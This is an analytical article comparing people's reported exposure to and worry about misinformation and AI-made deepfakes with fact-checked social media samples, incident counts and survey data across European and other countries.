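| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Videos of crisis events | 60% | 23% |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Talking heads, with sound | 87–88% | 11% |

The third study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), let people answer "uncertain", which they did for 5% of the real videos, so guessing would produce lower scores there. The last row gives figures for the hearing participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). The study's 80 participants each judged 30 clips in person, and the fakes had altered faces, lips or voices rather than wholly generated scenes. That may be why the hearing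 participants did so well. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants called 29.7% of the authentic clips manipulated. Two people who watch the same videos could therefore report very different exposure, depending on the evidence available to each.

People scrolling through a feed aren't told that half of the videos are fake, as participants in an experiment may be, so they probably suspect fewer real clips and miss more fakes. Pavão's participants spent about seven seconds on each image on average, which is more attention than most people give a post, and they did better when they looked for longer.

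People also judge whether media is fake by things other than the images. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to an AI-made recording from Sudan's civil war, in which the army's commander appeared to plan attacks on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments under one post sharing it, 82% expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI. Commenters more often attacked the person who had posted it. Some accepted the recording as real but disputed the caption, so they presumably would not have told a pollster that they had seen a deepfake. Mohamed also describes Sudanese users dismissing authentic footage as AI-made. Comments are an imperfect guide to beliefs, but these suggest that how many fakes people report seeing depends partly on whom they distrust.

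People's confidence doesn't help much in deciding whose reports to believe. Before the test, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, at 62%, but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Older participants, frequent users of AI tools and those who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be the most overconfident.

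### What the errors do to a count

Suppose someone sees 100 videos in a week, of which 6 are fake. They spot 3 of the fakes, miss the other 3, and wrongly suspect 10% of the real videos, a slightly lower share than hearing participants did in the study by Pasternak and colleagues. They would report seeing about 12 fakes, twice the real number, and about three-quarters of the videos they reported would be real.

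The number of fake videos a person reports seeing is R = hF + s(N − F), where N is the number of videos they saw, F is the number that were fake, h is the share of fakes they spot and s is the share of real videos they wrongly suspect. Because most videos are real, s affects R far more than F does.

| Invented case | Fakes among 100 videos | Real videos suspected | Fakes reported | Of which truly fake |
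| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 6 | 10% | 12.4 | 3 |
| Twice as many fakes | 12 | 10% | 14.8 | 6 |
| Twice as much suspicion | 6 | 20% | 21.8 | 3 |
| No fakes at all | 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 |

Doubling the number of fakes adds only about 2 to the reported number, while doubling the share of real videos that people suspect adds about 9. A person who becomes more suspicious would probably also catch about one more fake, but that hardly changes the total. If people could only guess, they would suspect fake and real videos at the same rate (h = s), and the reported number would not depend on the number of fakes. With the figures from Pavão's portraits, where h is 52% and s is 44%, twelve extra fakes would add about one to the reported number.

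The errors can also cancel out. If the person in the example wrongly suspected only 3.2% of the real videos, they would report 6 fakes, which is the right number, but half of those would be real videos.

Eurobarometer respondents answer "often" or "sometimes" rather than giving a number, and much of the content the survey covers is text, so the formula does not apply directly. But the same two errors affect their answers. Hungarians could be twice as likely as Finns to report frequent exposure because they encounter more false content, or because they doubt more true content.

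## Exposure as researchers measure it

People who report how many fakes they have seen may be counting real posts that they distrusted. Researchers can avoid this problem by having professionals check each post in a sample. Probably the most detailed recent attempt in Europe is SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), the project that produced the TikTok figures of 17% for Spain and 39% for France. In October 2025, Science Feedback and its partners, which include fact-checking organisations in Spain, Poland and Slovakia, studied Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in those three countries and France.

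### From 3.3 million posts to a checked sample

The researchers began with about 100 search terms in each language, covering the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the terms were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "Covid-19". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam". They collected about 3.3 million posts with about 18 billion views. The researchers also asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one.

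The choice of search terms may inflate the results, because fact-checkers kept an ambiguous or misleading term only if they found viral misinformation among its first 20 search results. Neutral terms probably bring in many more posts, which would limit this effect. On Facebook and Instagram, the researchers could download posts only from larger accounts, such as Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers, so the sample leaves out most ordinary users. It also includes no private messages.

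Search terms also return irrelevant posts, such as those that mention Covid-19 only to date an anecdote. The researchers took 20,000 random posts per platform and language and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove celebrity gossip, sport and other posts unrelated to public affairs in Europe. The model worked from transcripts of TikTok and YouTube videos, so videos that mislead only through their images may have been removed before a fact-checker saw them.

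From the remaining posts, the researchers drew about 500 for each platform in each country, or about 12,000 in total. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so the sample reflects what people saw rather than what users posted. Suppose a platform carried ten videos, a misleading one with 900,000 views and nine accurate ones with 100,000 views between them. Only a tenth of the videos would be misleading, but a draw weighted by views would pick the misleading one nine times out of ten.

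Fact-checkers then sorted the posts into categories. They labelled a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied something verifiably false or misleading that may cause public harm. Credible posts gave accurate information about public matters, and unverifiable posts were mostly opinion. Borderline posts supported a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. One such post on X insinuated that Jews and Ukrainians secretly control the Polish government. Abusive posts contained insults or hate speech but no false claim. The fact-checkers set aside posts that were irrelevant, deleted or in another language.

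The prevalence formula, misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible + unverifiable), leaves out borderline and abusive posts. If a sample contained 100 misinformation, 120 credible and 180 unverifiable posts, the prevalence would be 100 ÷ 400, or 25%, and adding 150 borderline and abusive posts would not change it.

In each country, one fact-checker labelled every post and a second independently labelled a fifth of them. The two chose the same category 85% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Science Feedback then calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new sample from the labelled posts 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the prevalence each time. In each round it also changed some labels at random, as often as the second fact-checker's review had changed them. In Slovakia, for example, six of the 68 posts that the first fact-checker had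 labelled abusive ended up as unverifiable, so each Slovak post labelled "abusive" had about a 9% chance of switching to "unverifiable" in any round. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### What the fact-checkers found

The table gives the results for the four countries together. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it shows AI-made misinformation as a share of the posts the formula counts.

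| Platform | Misinformation (95% interval) | Share of that misinformation with AI-made images or video | AI-made misinformation as a share of posts counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
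| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | None found | 0% |

Even on TikTok, fact-checkers identified no AI-made images or video in three-quarters of the misinformation. Health accounted for about 43% of all misinformation in the sample, the war in Ukraine for 23% and national politics for 12%. The most common misleading message was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases. Health also made up more than half of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and YouTube, so an AI-made video giving false medical advice is more typical than a faked speech by a president.

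Fact-checkers looked for AI only in TikTok posts they had already judged false or misleading, so the 6% leaves out harmless or accurate AI-made videos and does not measure how common synthetic media is there. They also identified AI by eye and left out AI-written text, which is harder to recognise. They are probably better at spotting AI than the volunteers in detection experiments, but they will still have missed some convincing fakes.

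View counts provide a rough check on the 6% estimate. The AI-made misinformation in the sample had about 34 million of the sample's 1.9 billion views, or about 1.8%. That is far below 6%, mainly because it covers all six platforms, including LinkedIn, where the fact-checkers found no AI-made misinformation. TikTok had 69% of the 34 million views, which is about 3.9% of the TikTok views in the sample. The remaining gap has two likely causes. The 1.9 billion views include borderline and abusive posts, which the formula omits. Adding up views also counts popularity twice, because popular posts were already more likely to enter the sample. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of what TikTok users see on these subjects.

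Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label from the platform or the person who posted it. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels elsewhere. These add up to 16.7%, so each is probably the platform's labeled posts as a percentage of the AI-made misinformation on all platforms. They cannot be the labeling rates within each platform, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%. The overall figure is therefore the one to use.

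The numbers would fit a pool of 109 posts, 18 of them labeled (15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube). If so, the findings about AI come from a small sample, and the true share of labeled posts could be anywhere from about 11% to 25%. Either way, most of the AI-made misinformation had no label.

### How much depends on the search terms

The intervals in the table allow for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) used the project's earlier data, from March and April 2025, to test the effect of that choice. They drew new lists from the original search terms, with some terms appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the prevalence from the posts those terms had found.

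For TikTok, the ordinary interval around the spring estimate of 20.1% was 17.9–22.6%. Varying the search terms widened it to 12.6–25.5%. For X, the interval widened from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. If the October figure for TikTok is equally sensitive to the search terms, its interval should be about 13 percentage points wide rather than five. The intervals for Facebook and Instagram hardly changed, but only because the researchers had no record linking posts there to particular terms. The ranking of the platforms is more certain than the figures, since TikTok ranked highest and LinkedIn lowest whichever uncertainties the researchers included.

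Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* puts the prevalence of misinformation in the first wave at about 20% on TikTok and 8% on YouTube. Both figures rose by several points in about six months, while the other platforms changed little. But TikTok and YouTube are also the platforms whose research interfaces became available to the project between the waves, so the researchers collected videos from both differently in October. The increase may be real, but two waves with different data access are not enough to establish it.

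### Why other researchers find far less

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed the behavioural research and called it a common misperception that average exposure to problematic content is high. That seems to contradict a study in which a quarter of TikTok posts were misleading, but most of the disagreement arises because researchers divide by different totals.

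The best-known low estimate comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Jennifer Allen and colleagues, 2020), which combined US data on television, computer and phone use from 2016 to 2018. It estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. News of any kind made up at most 14.2%, so fake news was about 1% of the news people consumed. The figures predate TikTok's rise and realistic AI video, but the method still shows how such small numbers arise.

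*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language paper on how people respond to fake news, cites another pair of estimates. Fake news accounted for 0.16% of the time people spent online, but 5% of the time they spent on online news. Both figures describe the same amount of fake news, but the second is about 30 times larger because people spent only about 3% of their online time on news.

The numerators also differ. Allen and colleagues counted by website, so everything on a site known for fake news counted as fake and nothing on other sites did. Their figure would leave out a TikTok user's claim that lemon detoxifies the body, but fact-checkers on the SIMODS project counted that kind of claim. Counting by website may also overstate the problem a little, because unreliable sites publish some accurate articles.

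The SIMODS result for TikTok can be converted into a figure like the American one. Credible and unverifiable posts are 75% of what the formula counts, so there are three of them for every misleading post. When Science Feedback also counted borderline and abusive posts, credible and unverifiable posts made up 56.8% of the larger total, and misleading posts made up a third as much, or about 19%. The next step requires an assumption about how much of people's viewing concerns these five subjects, which nobody outside TikTok knows.

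| What counts as the whole | Misinformation on TikTok | AI-made misinformation on TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading, credible and unverifiable posts on the five subjects | 25% | 6% |
| The same, plus borderline and abusive posts | 19% | 4.5% |
| All viewing, if the five subjects make up a tenth of it | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| All viewing, if they make up a twentieth | About 1% | 0.2% |

A twentieth is a reasonable guess because it lies between the 3% of online time and the 14% of all media use that the older studies found for news. The last row still covers only misinformation on the five subjects, which would probably exclude a fake video of a celebrity selling a cryptocurrency, so its figure is a low estimate of all the false content that users see.

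There are good arguments for both kinds of denominator. Experts who advised the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that monitors disinformation in the EU, recommended comparing misinformation with other content on similar topics. Someone who opens TikTok to learn about a vaccine cares about how much of the vaccine content is wrong, and unrelated videos don't change that share. But a denominator that leaves out most of what people watch cannot show how much of their overall viewing is misinformation. The result also depends on which posts count as on topic. When Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by every post that the fact-checkers had looked at, including the irrelevant ones, the spring figure for TikTok fell from 20.1% to 11.2%.

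An absolute number avoids some of this. Suppose someone watches 500 TikTok videos a week and one in twenty is about these subjects. Of those 25 videos, about five are misleading and one is AI-made. The five misleading videos are a fifth of what the person saw about public affairs and a hundredth of everything they watched. Whether five a week is a lot depends on how the videos affect people, which prevalence figures can't measure.

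### Who sees most of it

Averages also hide large differences between people. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* cites a 2023 study in which 1% of users made 65.3% of all visits to pages on fake-news sites. If 1,000 people averaged ten such visits each, the ten heaviest users would have averaged 653 and the other 990 about 3.5. The paper reports a similar pattern on Twitter (now X), where a tiny minority saw and shared about 75–80% of the fake news.

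If exposure is this concentrated, a country's average could double because a few thousand people visit fake-news sites more often, while most of the public notices no change. Conversely, a single fake could reach millions of people who rarely see any.

SIMODS cannot show whether exposure on TikTok or YouTube is as concentrated, because it counts views, not viewers. A million views could come from a million people or from a much smaller group that watches many similar videos. The older findings may not apply to these platforms, which recommend videos to people who did not look for them, whereas people usually reach a fake-news site by following a link or typing its address.

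Science Feedback's comparison of accounts gives some indirect evidence about exposure. Accounts that repeatedly post misinformation had fewer followers than credible accounts, but their posts received about five times as many views per follower on YouTube and X, and about twice as many on TikTok. Their videos may spread well beyond their regular audience, or their followers may be unusually devoted and watch nearly everything they post. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need the platforms' records of what individual users saw.

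### Why incident counts are not exposure

News stories about deepfakes often cite counts of incidents instead. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found 235 election-related deepfake incidents in 46 countries. The United States had 87, followed by India with 19, South Korea with 16, Taiwan with 13 and the UK with 10.

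An incident enters this database only if a news outlet reports it and Surfshark's researchers find the report. A country with many journalists, a free press and widely read English-language media will therefore tend to have more recorded incidents, even if its voters see no more deepfakes than voters elsewhere. In India, the gap between recorded incidents and exposure could be large. Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) cites an estimate that Indian parties spent $50 million on AI-generated content for the 2024 general election, yet the company's latest count for India, covering all its elections since 2020, is 19 incidents. Much of that content was probably open campaigning rather than deception, but the count doesn't measure how much of it voters saw.

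Adjusting for population also changes the ranking. Slovakia had five incidents, or nearly one per million inhabitants, compared with about one per four million in the United States and about one per 76 million in India. These rates don't measure exposure, because an audio clip heard by a few hundred people counts the same as a video that reached half the electorate.

According to the headline of Surfshark's 2025 study, election deepfakes "reached" 3.8 billion people. This figure is the combined population of the 38 countries with at least one incident, so it includes infants and people who have never been online. It would be the same if only one person had seen each deepfake.

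Other databases give very different totals. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, collected 231 deepfakes from social media around the US presidential election, between May and December 2024. Surfshark lists only 28 US incidents for all of 2024. The difference is probably partly because one incident can involve several clips, but searching social media directly also finds fakes that no journalist wrote about. German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 US election and four related to the UK's. *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents* (Williams, 2026) describes a database by the company identifAI with more than 10,000 incidents since 2020, a quarter of them political.

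The United States has by far the most cases in each of the databases. It may have the most in total, given its size and the number of its elections, but the counts cannot confirm this because they may share a bias towards events that get a lot of news coverage. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politician* reports that President Trump appeared in 90 of 156 recorded cases involving US politicians. This may be because people fake Trump more than anyone else, or because journalists are more likely to write about fakes of him.

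The platform figures suggest that news coverage affects which incidents Surfshark counts. Among the incidents where Surfshark could identify a social media platform, X appeared in 49% and TikTok in 29%. In the SIMODS sample, AI-made misinformation was about 12 times as common on TikTok as on X. The two datasets cover different subjects and countries, so both results can be right. But journalists and politicians follow X closely, and a fake there is more likely to become a news story than an AI-made doctor on TikTok.

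Counts of what AI tools produce are even further from exposure. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from video generators to get about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, including about 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. Many of these videos may never leave their makers' accounts. Sora's public feed, which the researchers recorded for 54 days in early 2026, was growing by only about 22 million videos a year. Even published videos may have no audience.

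### Measurements outside Europe

The closest equivalent to SIMODS outside Europe is *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the federal election. It used an automatic detector instead of fact-checkers and found that 5.9% of the images were AI-generated. It calls all of these deepfakes, but many were memes, illustrations or edited logos, so the figure is closer to the prevalence of synthetic images than to that of deepfakes in the strict sense.

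Detectors, like people reporting what they have seen, miss some fakes and mistake some real images for fakes. In a test on images from the same platforms, this detector recognised 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If those rates held for the whole collection, the measured share of 5.9% would imply a true prevalence of (5.9 − 0.8) ÷ (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6%. Livernoche and colleagues say that their figures are underestimates. This is probably true for X, where the same correction raises the share from 7.9% to 9.2%. But AI images were so rare on Bluesky that false alarms outnumber missed fakes, and the correction lowers the share from 2.2% to 1.8%.

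AI-generated images were 7.9% of the images on X but drew only 0.5% of the views, so counting only posts would overstate exposure to them about sixteenfold. The politically harmful ones drew 0.1% of the views. Most of the accounts that posted many AI-generated images had few followers. Fabricated images that looked like real news photographs, however, were less common but attracted more views than most of the political categories.

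The Canadian and European results for X are similar. AI-made misinformation was about 0.5% of what SIMODS counted there, and AI images of every kind drew 0.5% of views in Canada. The Canadian study did not cover TikTok or YouTube, where SIMODS found most of the AI-made misinformation. Its images also come from a single week in April 2025, and image generators have improved since then.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June. Because the researchers looked for viral items, their count is closer to a measure of exposure than a tally of news reports is. But without a figure for all the political content Brazilians saw, nobody can tell whether those items were a large or a tiny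 part of it.

There seem to be no comparable prevalence figures for any country in Africa, the Middle East, Asia, Latin America or Oceania. That includes Nigeria and Kenya, where the Reuters Institute found the most concern about what is real online. The United States has counts of deepfakes and older estimates of visits to fake-news sites, but apparently no recent cross-platform sample like the European one. In the EU, SIMODS covers four of the 27 member states.

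Researchers mostly blame a lack of data. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, concludes that deepfakes played a relatively small part in elections around the world. It also complains that, apart from a thin report by Meta, platforms did not publish the full extent of the problem, which makes its conclusion hard to check. *Misinformed about misinformation* notes that platforms are ending data sharing with researchers, particularly in the Global South. The EU's Digital Services Act gives European researchers a legal right to request public data, but X rejected the SIMODS application in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and had not answered the appeal by February 2026.

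## Comparing worry with exposure country by country

Only France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, where the SIMODS fact-checkers worked in 2025, seem to have both polls about false information and checked samples of what people see on social media. Among these four, worry comes closer to falling than rising with measured exposure. France has much more misinformation on its platforms than the others, while Spaniards worry more than anyone else in the EU.

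### Misinformation in the four countries

Amarasinghe and colleagues give the prevalence of misinformation on each platform in each country for March and April 2025.

| Platform | France | Slovakia | Poland | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 43.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| X | 20.0% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Facebook | 16.0% | 14.6% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Instagram | 12.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
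| YouTube | 10.9% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| LinkedIn | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| All six | 17.5% | 7.6% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

France had the highest figure on every platform, although the difference on LinkedIn was negligible. On X, the French share was more than three times that of any other country, so TikTok alone does not explain the French result. The other three countries were closer together, and their order varied by platform. Slovakia, for example, came second on Facebook and last on Instagram.

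The bottom row gives LinkedIn about as much weight as TikTok, because each platform supplied about 500 posts per country. A true national figure would weight platforms by the time people spend on them, which would probably widen France's lead. The four countries stayed in the same order when Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by all the posts that fact-checkers looked at, but the figures fell to 10.9% for France, 5.1% for Slovakia, 3.5% for Poland and 2.4% for Spain.

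Science Feedback gives approximate country results for October 2025. In France, misinformation was at about 39% on TikTok and 21% on X and Facebook. In Slovakia, it ranged from about 17% to 25% on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, and in Poland from 8% to 12% on every platform except X and LinkedIn. Spain had about 17% on TikTok and less elsewhere. The Slovak figure for TikTok was probably near the top of its range, because the four countries averaged 25% on TikTok. If Slovakia had been at 17%, a simple average would have been only about 21%, even with Poland at the top of its range, 12%.

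The next table compares these results with the surveys. For perceived exposure, Yanatma lists the EU countries where more than 40% of people report frequent exposure and those where 30% or fewer do. Poland and Slovakia are on neither list, so they must fall between those levels.

| Country | Highly worried about disinformation, Nov 2025 | Report frequent exposure, 2025 | Misinformation on TikTok, Oct 2025 | Misinformation on all six platforms, spring 2025 |
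| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Below 85% | 30% | 39% | 17.5% |
| Slovakia | Below 85% | 31–40% | 17–25% | 7.6% |
| Poland | Below 85% | 31–40% | 8–12% | 6.0% |
| Spain | 85%, highest in the EU | 52% | 17% | 5.0% |

### Ranking the four

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation ranks the countries in each column, squares the difference between each country's two ranks, and adds up the squares. For four countries, the correlation is 1 − (sum ÷ 10).

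Of the four countries, Spain ranks first on perceived exposure to misinformation but last on the prevalence fact-checkers measured in the spring figures for all six platforms. France's ranks are the reverse. The rank correlation between perceived exposure and measured prevalence is −0.8 if Slovakia ranks above Poland on perceived exposure, as it does on prevalence, and −1 if Poland ranks above Slovakia.

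The reversal is weaker with October's TikTok figures, because Spain moves up to third. The correlation is then −0.4 or −0.8, again depending on Poland and Slovakia.

The same method works for worry, because Spain's first place limits the correlation whatever the order of the other three countries. Spain's worry rank is three places from its rank in the spring figures. Even if the other three were in the right order behind it, each would be one place out, so the squared differences would sum to 12 (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) and the correlation could be no higher than −0.2. For October's TikTok figures, the highest possible correlation is 0.4.

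Four countries are too few for any of this to be statistically convincing. A correlation of −0.8 or lower occurs in four of the 24 possible orders, so it would arise by chance one time in six. Adding one more country would help a lot, because five countries have 120 possible orders.

The ranking of the lower three is also uncertain. When Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for both the choice of search terms and the fact-checkers' errors, the interval for all platforms was 16.7–23.1% in France, 5.5–16.3% in Slovakia, 4.0–9.2% in Poland and 3.2–7.2% in Spain. Only France's interval doesn't overlap the others. The comparison therefore shows only that France has unusually high prevalence and unusually low perceived exposure.

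### Why the French report so little and the Spanish so much

Spaniards would have to view far more posts on these subjects than the French to see more misinformation, because its prevalence is lower in Spain. With October's TikTok figures, they would need to watch 2.3 times as many videos on public affairs just to see the same number of misleading ones. With the spring figures for all platforms, they would need to view 3.5 times as many posts. Social media is the main news source for 42% of Spaniards, according to The Olive Press, but a gap that large between neighbouring countries seems unlikely.

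Spaniards may also see falsehoods in places that SIMODS does not cover, such as private messages, television or speeches by politicians. SIMODS also filtered out Spanish-language posts about South American politics, to keep the sample focused on Europe. A Spaniard whose feed includes false stories about Venezuela would count them when answering a survey, but the fact-checkers would not. The filter also removed French-language posts about African politics, so it explains the difference only if Latin American posts make up a larger share of Spanish feeds than African posts do of French feeds.

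The remaining explanation is that Spaniards are quicker to suspect what they see. Suppose that people in both countries recognise half of the misinformation they meet. Out of 100 relevant posts, a French person would see about 17 misleading ones and a Spaniard about five. If the French person also wrongly suspected 5% of the other posts, they would report about 13. The Spaniard would have to wrongly suspect about 11% of the other posts to report as many. A fairly modest difference in suspicion, similar in size to the differences between groups of volunteers in detection experiments, could hide a threefold difference in prevalence.

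According to The Olive Press, the Reuters Institute warned that the rise in concern it found in Spain does not directly prove that the country has more misinformation, only that the subject "has taken hold in the public consciousness of Spaniards".

### Worry and perceived exposure across the EU

Worry corresponds more closely to the exposure people report. The table compares worry about AI-made fakes in the November 2025 Eurobarometer with perceived exposure to disinformation in seven countries.

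| Country | Highly worried about AI fakes | Report frequent exposure to disinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyprus | 84% | 42% |
| Luxembourg | 79% | 45% |
| Malta | 79% | 45% |
| Finland | 73% | 26% |
| Netherlands | 73% | 32% |
| Denmark | 64% | 35% |
| Germany | 58% | 26% |

The rank correlation between worry and reported exposure is about 0.73. A correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance somewhat more than 5% of the time. Including Estonia would lower it to between 0.58 and 0.71, because only 47% of Estonians were highly worried about AI fakes, while between 31% and 40% reported frequent exposure. Spain would fit the pattern on the disinformation question, with the EU's highest worry and third-highest perceived exposure. Italy fits less well because it ranks near the top on most of the Eurobarometer's worries but reports less exposure than is typical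 of southern Europe.

Nearly three-quarters of Finns are highly worried about AI fakes, but only a quarter think they often see disinformation. They may be worried about fakes they expect to see rather than fakes they have seen. The two questions also cover different things, since most disinformation involves no AI.

The agreement between worry and perceived exposure is weak evidence that worry tracks exposure. Both are opinions, and a person who suspects a lot of what they read tends to score high on both. The data from the four SIMODS countries also did not show that perceived exposure is a good stand-in for measured exposure.

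Yanatma finds that perceived exposure is generally higher in the south and east of the EU and lower in the north and west. Luxembourg and Ireland are higher than their regions would suggest, while Czechia, Italy and Portugal are lower. The four SIMODS countries fit the regional pattern, with Spain highest, Poland and Slovakia in the middle, and France lowest. Region predicts the exposure people report better than the fact-checkers' samples do. Yanatma found no strong relation between perceived exposure and people's confidence in recognising disinformation, which ranges from 49% in Poland to 84% in Malta.

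### What predicts worry in a larger set of countries

The largest attempt to explain worry across countries, *Who is afraid of fake news?* (Knuutila, Neudert and Howard, 2022), modelled the answers that about 154,000 people in 142 countries gave in 2019. Just under 60% of regular internet users worried about misinformation, but the share ranged from about three-quarters in Latin America and the Caribbean to less than a third in South Asia. Young people and people with low incomes worried most, and worry was highest in countries with liberal democratic governments. Differences between countries were unrelated to the prevalence of misinformation.

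Some of these predictors have not held up well in later surveys. In Pew's 2025 survey, people over 50 worried more than young adults in eight countries and less in only two. The Eurobarometer found no age difference in worry about AI fakes, and less worry among people with the least schooling, who also tend to have lower incomes. Regional differences depend on the question. Worry was lowest in South Asia in 2019, but in Pew's 2024 survey Bangladesh was among the countries most likely to call made-up news a very big problem. Pew asked about a national problem and tried to reach all adults, whereas the 2019 result covers the worries of internet users. Bangladesh may also have changed between the surveys.

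The lack of a link between worry and prevalence is the finding that best fits the SIMODS comparison. But nobody has checked samples of posts in anything like 142 countries, so any measure of prevalence on that scale must be much cruder than the European one, and a crude measure can hide a real relationship. Still, two independent comparisons that found no link using very different methods are more informative than either alone.

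The link with liberal democracy could arise because a free press reports on misinformation, or because people in such countries can say what worries them without fear. Konrad Bleyer-Simon of the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom told Yanatma that disinformation does more damage in polarised and unequal societies with weak schools, low trust in institutions and confrontational politicians. He said that countries are more resilient when they have strong public broadcasters and people usually get their news from news media. These factors would predict worry only if worry tracks damage. Finland has a strong public broadcaster and, as he would expect, low perceived exposure, but its worry about AI fakes is above the EU average.

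### Israel

Israel is the clearest exception in the other direction. Only 43% of Israelis in Pew's survey were worried, against a median of 72%, yet Israel is among the countries with the most recorded deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* reports that Israel accounted for 6.6% of the 10,000 incidents that the detection company identifAI analysed for 2020 to 2026. The United States accounted for 46.9%, the UK 8.2%, India 7.2% and Iran 2.9%. That is about 66 incidents per million people in Israel and about 14 in the United States.

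The comparison is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears, partly because the two sources cover different periods. Pew finished its interviews before the June 2025 war with Iran, while the incident count continues into 2026 and includes any incidents from that war and later fighting. The count also covers financial fraud, which few people would have in mind when a pollster asks about threats to the country.

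Several other explanations are hard to test. One is that people at war worry less about false information because they face more serious threats, such as terrorism. In the EU, worry about disinformation and worry about war seem to go together. Spaniards, for example, are near the top on both disinformation and wars close to the EU. But Spaniards are not living through a war, so this pattern may not apply to people who are. A better test would be whether the Israelis who worry most about terrorism are less likely than other Israelis to worry about false information.

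The interview method probably explains part of the gap, since Israel was the only rich country where Pew interviewed people face to face. Worry rose in Hungary and Poland when Pew switched to telephone interviews there. Increases of the same size would put the Israeli figure between 52% and 63%, which would close between a third and two-thirds of the gap to the median but still leave Israel well below it.

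Pew asked the same question everywhere, so its wording alone cannot explain much. Translation could still have affected the answers, or Israelis could understand "false information online" differently from other people. About a tenth of Israelis gave no rating, which suggests that some found the question hard to answer.

Confidence in institutions is the least convincing explanation. If Israelis were calm because they trusted their government to handle hostile propaganda, the government's supporters should be the calmest. But a right-wing coalition was in power during the interviews, and Israel was the only one of the 25 countries where people on the right worried more than people on the left. Trust in the army or the security services might still matter, since it extends beyond the government's voters.

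The most useful test would be to ask Israelis Pew's question again, because they have since lived through a wave of fakes about their country, some in Hebrew. A large rise from the earlier 43% would support the idea that worry responds to events, while an unchanged figure would be hard to reconcile with it.

Incident counts predict worry poorly for other countries too. The United States has by far the most recorded deepfakes, but 65% of Americans are concerned about what is real and fake online, according to EMARKETER, only three points above the average for the 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's survey. The figure is 66% in the Philippines, according to Vera Files, though the country is not among the five most targeted that Biometric Update lists.

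### Changes over time

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its language, press and political habits change slowly. The timing of recent increases also seems to fit the claim that worry tracks something. In the Reuters Institute's survey, concern rose by at least four points in every Western European market between early 2025 and early 2026. Between those surveys, SIMODS found that misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8% to 12% on YouTube.

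The country results make this match less impressive, because France and Spain, the only Western European countries in SIMODS, moved in different directions on TikTok.

| | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French TikTok | 43% | 39% |
| Spanish TikTok | 8% | 17% |
| Polish TikTok | 8% | 8–12% |
| Slovak YouTube | 7.5% | 17–25% |

In Spain, misinformation on TikTok roughly doubled and concern rose from 69% to 74%, as expected if worry tracks exposure. In France, misinformation on TikTok did not rise and may have fallen slightly, yet concern rose by at least four points. Concern therefore rose at most one point more in Spain than in France. The difference should have been larger if misinformation on TikTok had driven worry.

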